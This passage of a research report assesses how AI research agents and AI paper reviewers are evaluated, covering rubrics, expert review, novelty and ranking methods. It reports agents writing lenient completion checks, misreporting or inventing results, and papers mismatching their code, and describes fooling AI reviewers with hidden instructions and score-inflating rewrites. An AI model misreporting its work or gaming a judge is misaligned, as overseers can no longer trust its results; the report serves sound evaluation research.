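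Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a completion check based on that program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 experimental runs had finished, and the agent relied on this result in its later reviews. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluation had responded to criticism by adding caveats.

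Lee and colleagues compared different tasks attempted by the same agent and found no meaningful link between the length of the run and the share of conditions met.

### How 84% becomes zero

None of GPT-6 Astra's papers was valid, even though it met 83.6% of the direction-specific conditions, which cover completeness and sufficiency.

| Gate | GPT-6 Astra submissions meeting every condition | Meeting at least 90% |
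|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Completeness | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a rubric has 20 direction-specific conditions, and that the agent meets each one with probability 0.836, independently of the others. The probability that it meets all of them is

0.836^20 ≈ 0.028

So about 3% of its papers would pass, even though the average paper meets nearly 17 of the 20 conditions. The probability that none of 15 papers passes is

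(1 − 0.028)^15 ≈ 0.65

Zero is therefore the most likely result, and it becomes more likely as the rubric gets longer. With 30 conditions, only 0.5% of papers would pass. With 20 conditions, 3% would pass if the rule allowed no failures, and about 34% if it allowed two (the 90% threshold). This difference in pass rates has nothing to do with the agent, since the papers are the same.

In practice, conditions are not independent. If an agent's failures were concentrated in a few very bad papers, the rest would pass, so an agent that met 84% of conditions could have up to 84% of its papers accepted. GPT-6 Astra's failures were spread across all its submissions. A single requirement that nearly every submission misses can also bring the pass rate close to zero. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records, and 83 missed the scientific targets. The other 52 met those targets but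 failed for other reasons, some of which a scientist might forgive.

An all-or-nothing rule makes sense for integrity, because a single invented result can make a whole paper untrustworthy, but it makes less sense for a missing plan file. A better rubric would apply the rule only to conditions serious enough that failing one should fail the whole paper, and report the percentage of the other conditions that the paper meets. The scientist should mark the serious conditions before seeing any submission, so that an assessor can't choose them to get the desired result.

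### What a rubric leaves out

A paper must meet every condition in these rubrics to be good enough, but one that meets them all could still be dull or unimportant. To see how much the rubrics missed, Lee and colleagues asked the original authors to read three AI-written follow-ups each, without telling them which agent had written which, and compared the authors' criticisms with the rubrics.

The rubrics covered all 41 of the experts' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, and 94% of the 133 weaknesses they would have raised as reviewers. Coverage fell to 75% for the 73 comments on scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another said that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had given that paper credit for discussing the literature because it included comparisons,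 but the expert objected that they did not support the argument.

The comparison also can't show that the rubrics would recognise a good paper, because none of the submissions was valid. A rubric that rejects every paper would also have agreed with the experts. Grading good human work with the same rubrics would test this, but nobody has yet pursued these 15 directions. Scientists could instead write a rubric for a project that a colleague has nearly finished and see whether the colleague's paper passes. If they consider the paper excellent but it fails several conditions, those conditions are probably too strict or the judge is misreading them.

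It is also unclear how far the rubrics reflect the scientists' own standards. An AI model drafted the rubrics, and the scientists' 112 edits average about seven per task. The drafts may have been good, or busy scientists may have let questionable conditions stand. Having the scientists write the fatal conditions themselves, before reading any draft, would remove some of this doubt and take little time.

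### Why misreporting appeared in only one of the studies

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the raw records of their runs and found no significant reward hacking. By this they mean hiding or misrepresenting work to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents abandoned their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found integrity failures in 114 of 135 submissions.

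The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both teams tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Lee and colleagues' test, all 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity gate and had a mismatch between paper and code.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. If an agent changes a script after writing its paper and leaves one number out of date, it fails Lee and colleagues' gate, whatever the reason. Kirgis and colleagues wouldn't count this as reward hacking, because the mistake doesn't make the conclusion more attractive. The gap widens further because failing a single condition is enough to fail the gate.

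The tasks also differed. An agent with a long list of required experiments and files has many chances to claim work it didn't do. The agents in the shadow evaluation could narrow their claims until the evidence supported them, and they did so repeatedly. The main agent also had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents, and it caught five cases where they had invented or misrepresented results. Without that instruction, some of those results might have reached the final papers.

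Finding out how much of the difference is a matter of definition would take fairly little work. Kirgis and colleagues have released the materials from one of their two main runs, so somebody could write an integrity rubric for that run's question and apply it to the finished paper.

Other evidence suggests that rates of misreporting vary widely between AI agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 117 papers by three agents that had chosen their own topics. Manual checks found a mismatch between the paper and the underlying work in 5% of papers from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and in 77% of those from Kimi Code, running Kimi K2.5. Reviewers scored the papers much lower once they could see the code and records. Assessors should therefore measure misreporting for the model and software in use, and say whether they count careless errors.

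### Evidence from the natural sciences

Both designs depend on unpublished questions, which are hard to obtain. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead used published studies on topics including machine learning for drug data and macroeconomic modelling. Specialists other than the original authors compared the AI-written papers with the published ones. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) report that none of the five AI systems matched the scope or depth of the original work. Results from the same system also varied between runs, and the papers had serious gaps in their coverage of the literature.

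Such a test is easier to organise with published studies, and graders who didn't write the original study have less reason to favour its approach. But an agent may already have seen the answer. Success would then be hard to interpret, while these failures would be more striking, because access to the original could only have helped.

Gulluoglu and colleagues, who share a senior researcher with Ahmed's team, ran their own tests on three practical problems. One was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. Kosmos worked for about eight hours and produced a polished report that claimed several major discoveries. The specialists noticed that Kosmos had missed two important datasets and had treated two others as independent when they were nearly identical, so developing a prediction on one and testing it on the other would prove very little. A reviewer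 who didn't know these datasets could easily have accepted the report.

The researchers then combined and cleaned the data themselves, using AI as a coding assistant, and gave them to Kosmos. Kosmos tried an approach similar to theirs but scored 0.51 when predicting outcomes in a group of patients it had not trained on, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers scored between 0.61 and 0.63, which is also modest. On another problem, predicting properties of potential drugs from small datasets, Kosmos matched the human expert. These comparisons are easier to interpret than a grade alone because they include a human result on the same data, although the people making the comparisons had also produced that result.

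Specialists can also grade research that involves new experiments on people. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that carried out three cognitive science studies with human participants and wrote them up. The system's developers used structured expert review to assess the manuscripts because they knew of no objective test.

### Choosing a design

A shadow evaluation better suits a laboratory that wants to know whether it can hand an entire project to an agent. The graders can respond to an approach that nobody anticipated, and the logs help explain why the agent failed. But an expert needs days to review each paper, so the method can't easily be used to rank nine agents or detect a small improvement.

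A rubric suits that kind of comparison, as long as a scientist can say beforehand what success requires. Most of the expert's work comes before the first submission, and grading is then quick. Lee and colleagues' judge took about 63 hours to grade all 135 submissions, or 28 minutes each. But a brilliant, unexpected answer might fail because the conditions were written for a more conventional one.

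The two methods also work well together. An assessor could use a short list of fatal conditions to screen out papers whose numbers don't match their logs, then ask specialists to read the rest in full. If few papers pass, the specialists have little to read. They should also read a random sample of the rejected papers to check that the screen isn't discarding good work.

Any such result can go out of date quickly. In Lee and colleagues' own test, GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the direction-specific conditions, up from 74.9% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 80.0%, up from 60.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The shadow evaluation used only the older model from each pair. Strict pass rates can also rise suddenly. On the imaginary rubric with 20 conditions, an agent that meets 84% of them passes about 3% of the time, but it would pass 36% of the time at 95% and 82% at 99%. A policymaker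 who watches only the number of valid papers could see almost no change for several generations of models and then a jump, while the share of conditions met would have shown steady progress.

Developers of newer systems already report better results. *ScientistTwo* (2026), for example, reports that its system produces expert-level research, based on scores from two AI reviewing tools. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient of the tools in the shadow evaluation and recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected. The system may well be better than its predecessors, but a shadow evaluation would be a more convincing test of whether experts agree.

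Testing a newer agent would require new questions, because the Personas paper has been public since July 2026 and the agent could find the answer online or may have learned it in training. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly with more papers and newer models. Each round will use different questions, so scores could change partly because the questions are easier or harder. Running one older model on every new set would help show how much of the change comes from the questions.

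## Using AI models as reviewers

Specialists may need days to grade a paper in depth, while an AI model can review one for less than a dollar. Developers therefore use AI reviewers (models that assess or score research papers) to compare research agents and report progress. The value of these scores depends on how the developers built the reviewer and what they tested it against.

### How an AI reviewer works

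The simplest AI reviewer is a single request that contains the paper and an instruction to review it. More elaborate ones add written criteria and combine several runs. Lu and colleagues built one, the Automated Reviewer, to score the AI Scientist's papers. It works as follows:

1. Software extracts the text from the PDF.
2. o4-mini, an OpenAI model, reads the text along with NeurIPS's guidelines for reviewers. It lists strengths and weaknesses, gives scores and recommends acceptance or rejection.
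3. The same model repeats this with identical instructions until there are five reviews.
4. The model then acts as an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, and makes the final decision.

The Automated Reviewer sees only the finished paper, not the code or logs, and it doesn't search the literature.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough design, which the large AI conference AAAI used for its 2026 meeting. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could check the mathematics by running Python code and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got an AI review, clearly labelled as such, in addition to their human ones. The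 AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the system produced them all in less than a day.

### Testing a reviewer against human decisions

The most common test is to give an AI reviewer papers that a conference has already judged and count how often it makes the same decision. Plain accuracy is misleading here, because conferences reject most papers. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the reviewer's success on the two kinds of paper:

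balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) / 2

Suppose a conference accepted 35 of 100 papers. A judge that rejects everything has an accuracy of 65%. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on accepted papers (0%) and rejected papers (100%), is only 50%, no better than a coin toss. Lu and colleagues found nearly this pattern in GPT-4o, which correctly accepted 12% of the accepted papers and correctly rejected 97% of the rejected ones. At those rates, it would judge about 67 of the 100 papers correctly, but it would reject about 31 of the 35 that the conference accepted.

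| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject (2017–2024 papers) | 65% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 54% | 3% | 88% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 65% | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 63% | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 73% | 66% | 17% | 52% |

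The Automated Reviewer was tested on papers submitted to ICLR. Lu and colleagues tested the 2025 papers separately because o4-mini's training data might have included the earlier papers and the decisions on them. The drop from 69% to 66% is within the margin of error, so memorization probably explains little of the result. The human figures measure how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

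Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs on par with humans. Its balanced accuracy is on par, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Accepting so many rejected papers is a serious weakness when reviewing AI-written papers, most of which may be weak. Suppose that a conference would accept 10 out of 100 such papers. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90, so only about 15% of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference would accept, compared with about 24% for the human committee.

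The wording of the reviewer's instructions also strongly affects the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. When Lu and colleagues told a single-review version to lean towards rejection if uncertain, wrong acceptances fell from 45% to 18% and wrong rejections rose from 15% to 41%. Telling it to lean towards acceptance raised wrong acceptances to 88%. A developer can therefore greatly change an agent's acceptance rate just by rewording the reviewer's instructions.

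With its usual instructions, the Automated Reviewer rated all three of The AI Scientist's workshop submissions below the acceptance threshold. After Lu and colleagues adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it passed one, the same paper the human reviewers had favoured. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random choice among the three would have matched a third of the time.

Even perfect agreement with human decisions wouldn't show that an AI reviewer can detect bad research, because the AI would reproduce the oversights of human reviewers, who often don't open the code. CMU researchers who built a rival reviewing tool call such agreement a shallow proxy because it doesn't show whether an AI's criticisms are useful.

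### Rising scores with newer models

Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to measure progress. They ran the AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025, and papers produced with newer models generally scored higher. The model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this a "clear scaling law" and expects future versions to be substantially more capable.

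The trend is statistically strong, although each point on Lu and colleagues' chart averages only three or six papers. No human graded those papers, so the scores could have risen because newer models do better science or merely because they write in a style that o4-mini scores higher. The trend's direction is probably right, since newer models also met more of the conditions in Lee and colleagues' rubrics, but an AI judge did that grading too. Specialists could test the trend fairly cheaply by scoring a few dozen of the papers without knowing which model wrote each one.

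### Planted errors

Another way to test an AI reviewer is to insert known errors into sound papers and count how many it catches. Biswas and colleagues had an AI model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous AAAI conference, and a second model checked whether each review identified the error.

| Type of error | Single instruction | AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
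| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The staged design helps, but it can also lose information. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

Because the errors are planted, this test has known correct answers, which the comparison with conference decisions lacks. But a reviewer that complains about everything would score well on catch rate alone, so the test also needs to count false alarms on unaltered papers. False alarms are harder to count automatically. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI judges decided whether a review had caught a planted error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they decided whether a complaint about a clean paper was justified, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. An assessor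 can therefore rely largely on AI judges to check whether reviews caught the planted errors, but needs people to judge complaints about clean papers.

Artificial errors may also be unusually easy to spot, especially for a model similar to the one that planted them. And the test doesn't require the reviewer to judge whether a sound paper was worth writing.

### Asking authors and editors

After AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. On the other three, respondents thought they overemphasised minor issues more than human reviews did, made more technical errors and gave slightly more bad advice.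 The most common written complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole preference, because committee members shared it, though less strongly than authors. Some of the authors' preference may still reflect resentment of human reviewers who recommended rejection, since the AI reviewer made no recommendations.

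King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make a much stronger claim. They studied 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. In a survey, 88% of responding authors rated their human review as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with specially written instructions and web access. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which were AI-written.

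The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often. King and Worthington tried to address some of the obvious objections. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and repeated the comparison, in case GPT-5.5 preferred AI prose, and they checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts.

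In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects that AI models produce similar judgments, so one model's approval of another's output is poor evidence of quality. He adds that editors can't judge a review's scientific depth if they haven't read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers. He also points out that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal publication cycle. Authors in such a cycle must answer every comment, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper.

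Li is right about depth, because a review can be accurate, thorough and well written and still miss the reason a paper fails. But he goes too far in concluding that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey, which he praises for its scale, preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Other evidence is mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. According to CMU's summary, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

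King and Worthington's study is good evidence that AI gives useful advice on human-written drafts. A more basic limit is that it doesn't test whether an AI can score papers, which developers need it to do when comparing research agents. rapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author revise, not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard.

### AI judges that think alike

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared AI and human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviewers also gave higher scores, with GPT reviewers averaging 7.3 out of 10 and Claude reviewers 6.1, compared with 4.3 for humans. The AI reviews reused the same questions across papers, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's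 reviews of 21.7% of papers.

Adding more AI reviewers barely helps if they share their mistakes. Suppose every AI reviewer's score correlates at 0.49 with every other's and at 0.15 with the human score, and that all the scores are equally spread out. The average of k AI reviewers then correlates with the human score at

0.15 × √(k / (1 + 0.49(k − 1)))

Three reviewers reach 0.18, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 0.21. The starting figure of 0.15 is rough because it comes from a small sample of papers, and noise in the human scores also lowers it. But adding judges has a limited benefit in any group with a common bias, including the Automated Reviewer's five runs of one model.

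Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 papers that had received both human-written and AI-generated reviews. An accepted paper had an 82% chance of having a higher average human score than a rejected one, compared with 71% for the AI scores. The decision-makers could see all the reviews, so they may simply have trusted the human-sounding ones more.

AI reviewers can agree overall and still disagree sharply about a particular paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had AI agents write five papers on questions the agents chose. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder then reviewed each paper twice, in assessments Fujimura calls uncalibrated. One paper asked how well published weather forecasts reveal the chance that several places will exceed a temperature threshold together. Gemini gave it 6 out of 10 both times and asked for minor revisions. Muse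 Wonder gave it 4 both times and recommended rejection once and major revision once. Each model's two scores for a paper differed by only about half a point on average, so the gap came mainly from a difference in standards. Running either model ten more times would have made its score look more certain but would not have shown which model's score was right.

Agents4Science, an experimental conference for research led by AI, used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to filter submissions. It received more than 300, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026). The 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.48 between the AI reviewers. The organisers had tuned the AI reviewers' instructions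 on past ICLR papers, which is good practice. But the experts read only papers that had passed the filter, so we can't tell how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected.

Averaging can also let one reviewer dominate the combined ranking, which happens when its scores are more spread out than the others'. Rescaling each reviewer's scores to the same spread fixes this. *Research Analysis*, a personal and undated analysis of three AI reviewers, gives their average scores as 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale, and argues that the most generous one dominates because its numbers are bigger. That isn't quite right, because if one reviewer added two points to every paper, the ranking would stay the same. Generosity does matter when there is a fixed cutoff, as at Agents4Science.

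### Fooling an AI reviewer

The crudest attack is to hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the paper, for example in invisible text. Agents4Science scanned every submission for hidden instructions and found them in two.

Baumann and colleagues tested an attack that breaks no conference rule. They gave an AI model a paper and its AI review, and told it to rewrite the text without running new experiments, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of instructions and models, the rewrite raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust", and many of the rest were interpretations that the results did not support.

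*BadScientist* (2025) describes an agent that writes convincing papers about fabricated research. AI reviewers accepted many of these papers, often after raising concerns about their integrity. Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication helped little. OpenAI's o3 caught 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 44.9% of the genuine ones. In the same test, o4-mini, the model behind the Automated Reviewer, caught none. Newer models may do better, but the mismatch between written concerns and decisions is still worth guarding against, because a developer who records only the overall score would miss the concerns.

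AI reviewers can be biased even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. Of their 30 judgements, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the AI paper and three were ties. A split that narrow could easily be chance, but if the AI scores had matched human views of quality, the two people should have preferred the AI paper in most of these comparisons.

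### Training or selecting on the judge's score

Once an agent's developers use an AI reviewer's score as a target, Goodhart's law applies, and it does so even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts and submits the one with the highest score. On average, the winner's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the winner's expected quality is only

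r × 2.5 standard deviations above the mean

With r = 0.5, half of the apparent gain is real. With r = 0.15, the winner is less than 0.4 standard deviations better than a typical draft. The winner's score also can't be used to measure its quality, because the draft won partly because the reviewer overrated it. The same bias arises when people choose between reviewer designs. The configuration Lu and colleagues chose had a balanced accuracy of 77% in the small comparison used to select it, and 69% in the larger test.

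Training is worse than selection because it can lower r. An agent rewarded for high scores will learn whatever raises them, and changing the style is much easier than running a better experiment. Revising a paper until an AI reviewer approves has a similar effect on a smaller scale. In the shadow evaluation, the agents responded to AI criticism largely by adding caveats.

Scoring the final papers with a different model is only a partial precaution. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, GPT models did the rewriting, and Claude's scores also rose, though usually by less than the GPT reviewers' scores. An improvement that appears only in AI scores might still be an improvement in style, whichever model gives the scores.

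### Rules for use

The judge should come from a different model family than the agent, and nobody should have used it to train the agent or choose among its drafts. Two judges from different families are better than one, as long as the developer reports their scores separately. An average of 5 would hide an informative gap like the one between 6 and 4 in Fujimura's study.

Before scoring anything new, the developer should fix the instructions and test the judge on papers of known quality, including recent ones that it can't have seen in training. This gives two error rates, which can correct the judge's results. If the judge accepts a share s of good papers, a share f of bad ones and a share a of the agent's papers, the estimated share of good papers is

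(a − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the Automated Reviewer accepts 60% of an agent's papers. With its 2025 error rates, s is 0.83 and f is 0.52, so the estimate is 0.08 / 0.31, or about 26%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on AI-written papers as on human-written ones. The *LLM-REVal* results cast doubt on that assumption, so the calibration set should include AI-written papers that specialists have graded.

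Some of the papers used to test an AI reviewer should contain planted errors of the kinds that matter most, such as test data leaking into training. The test should also include copies without the errors, to measure false alarms. The AI reviewer should get the code and logs as well as the paper. In Fujimura's study, a reviewer that could rerun the analyses found that one draft reported an effect in its abstract even though scrambled data had produced changes just as large. Any integrity concern the AI reviewer raises should go to a person, whatever the paper's overall score.

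Specialists should read a random sample of the papers, including about 30 that the AI judge rejected, without seeing the AI scores. If 10% of the rejected papers were good, a random sample of 30 of them would have a 96% chance of containing at least one good paper.

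## Judging novelty and importance

AI reviewers are a poor guide to whether a paper is new. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research that found their reviews focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than experts' reviews do. People can judge novelty more easily than importance, because novelty depends only on whether someone had already published the idea.

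### Searching for earlier work

An AI model can describe an old method in new terms, and a search for those terms will then find nothing. It is safer to compare the methods themselves:

1. List the paper's contributions separately.
2. Describe each one without the paper's own vocabulary: what goes in, what the method does to it and what comes out.
3. Search for that description, including in neighbouring fields that may use other names.
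4. Read the closest matches in full and compare them with the new method step by step.
5. Ask the authors of any close match whether the two methods are really the same.

AI models can help with the third step, as GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems.

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, not just rate how original each one seemed. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method either matched an existing method step for step or borrowed heavily from one. The earlier papers' authors checked these findings. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for finding this copying, and some of the copied material had passed several layers of filtering and expert review.

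A sample of 50 is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 38%. The figure would also mean less if the same search of human proposals found nearly as many matches. But it still undermines the common practice of relying on an expert's reading to judge novelty, because an expert who finds a proposal original has shown only that they don't recognise its source.

Research that borrows a known method can still be novel if it applies the method to a new problem. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks in AI-written solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The trick, which had not been used on those problems before, replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer was stunned, and called the solutions deeply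 creative.

### Ideas that seemed new until people tried them

Two linked studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University tested whether ideas that experts rate as novel lead to better research. In the first study, in 2024, each of 49 researchers wrote a proposal about prompting language models, and an AI agent produced another 49. Then 79 reviewers scored proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

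The agent in the study generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The program that ranked the ideas agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so neither the program nor the reviewers could reliably tell good ideas from bad ones.

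In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas, assigned at random. The AI had produced 24 of these ideas and experts had produced 19. The researchers spent a little over 100 hours per idea on average. They made about three changes to the details of each experiment but didn't change the algorithms. Another 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

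Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a finished project can see results that reviewers of a proposal have to guess. Six AI ideas were carried out without a planned evaluation by human judges, but this explains only a small part of the fall.

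The fall in reviewers' novelty scores is odd because, if the algorithms did not change, each method was about as new after the experiment as before it. The scores must therefore partly reflect something else, such as how promising an idea sounds. Or perhaps a full write-up makes it easier to notice that a method resembles an earlier one. Gupta and Pruthi generated proposals with code that Si had released, so some of the apparently original ideas in the first study may have had unrecognised sources too.

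The experiment covered 43 projects in one field, and its ideas came from 2024 models, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems. Later evidence still gives little reason to rely on originality alone. In the shadow evaluation, the expert rejected the Personas agent's paper despite giving it a good mark for originality. *Measuring the Gap* instead examines whether AI ideas as a group resemble the ideas in human papers. This matters because someone judging proposals one at a time won't notice an agent returning to the same 200 ideas.

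A laboratory that wants to compare AI and human ideas should carry out a random sample of each before trusting the scores. This takes a lot of researchers' time, roughly 4,400 hours in the second study.

### Ranking problems in advance

A literature search can help judge whether a result is new, but there is no equivalent for judging importance. One substitute is to rank open problems by importance before anyone knows which of them AI will solve, so that nobody can promote a result afterwards by claiming its question was always important.

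Mathematics has several lists of important open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems sorted into tiers of significance, based largely on the opinions of an editorial board of mathematicians. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposes counting solutions to problems on older lists, such as David Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize Problems, and calls this a crude metric. The longest ranking is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which AI models compared problems two at a time on how much a solution would matter, how central the problem is to its field, how famous it is and its possible practical use. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

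Judging research by a list of open problems gives no credit for answering a question nobody had thought to ask. It can also be hard to tell when a listed problem is solved. ProofAtlas marks 243 of its 500 entries as open with some special cases solved, so a count of "progress" could include almost half the list. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site, but Quanta Magazine notes that people had solved some of them years earlier.

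Publishing a list of open problems also draws attention to them. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes how anyone can now paste a respected mathematician's open problem into an AI model, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. He calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Once companies choose problems because they are on the list, solving one is a weaker sign of new ideas, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

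### Comparing results in pairs

Most people find it hard to give a discovery a mark out of ten and easier to say which of two discoveries matters more. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. Each paper i has a strength sᵢ, which is a positive number, and the probability that an expert prefers paper i to paper j is

P(i preferred to j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose that 15 experts compare three papers. Ten prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and twelve prefer A to C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly:

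- A against B: 4 / (4 + 2) = 10/15
- B against C: 2 / (2 + 1) = 10/15
- A against C: 4 / (4 + 1) = 12/15

Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. In this example, the first two results are enough to predict the third. This makes the method practical for long lists, because not every pair has to be compared. ProofAtlas, for example, chose its 500 problems from a pool of 1,273, which contains 809,628 possible pairs.

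The comparisons can also show that experts are not using a single scale. Suppose ten of the fifteen experts prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and ten prefer C to A. This can happen if they judge one pair by theory and another by usefulness. The model would then give all three papers the same strength, and a reader who saw only the scores would think the experts found them equally important. The assessor should therefore publish the votes for each pair. Fifteen experts are also too few to separate close rivals, because a vote of ten to five is compatible with a true rate of preference for A anywhere from 38% to 88%.

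The best-known precedent dates from 2018, when Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. In physics, 93 researchers judged 1,370 pairs. They rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest. In chemistry and medicine, the survey found at most a small improvement over time.

Scientists can evidently compare discoveries, even ones made decades apart. But physicists learn quantum mechanics as students and use it every day, so they may overrate the decades that produced it. Recent discoveries have also had less time to prove useful. A fairer comparison for AI-produced work would mix AI and human results from the same year and hide from the judges which are which.

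Using AI models as judges makes thousands of comparisons affordable. ProofAtlas combines judgements from several model families and gives the most weight to those from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies' models also solve the problems on the list, so a ranking by mathematicians would be a useful check.

### Forecasting citations, or waiting

Researchers can forecast a paper's citations as soon as it exists, and citations are easier to predict than review scores. A simple model that reads only the title and abstract makes better predictions than AI reviewers do, though it does not match the consistency of human reviewers. Prediction is harder from the hypothesis alone, which fits what Si and colleagues found about judging ideas before anyone has tried them.

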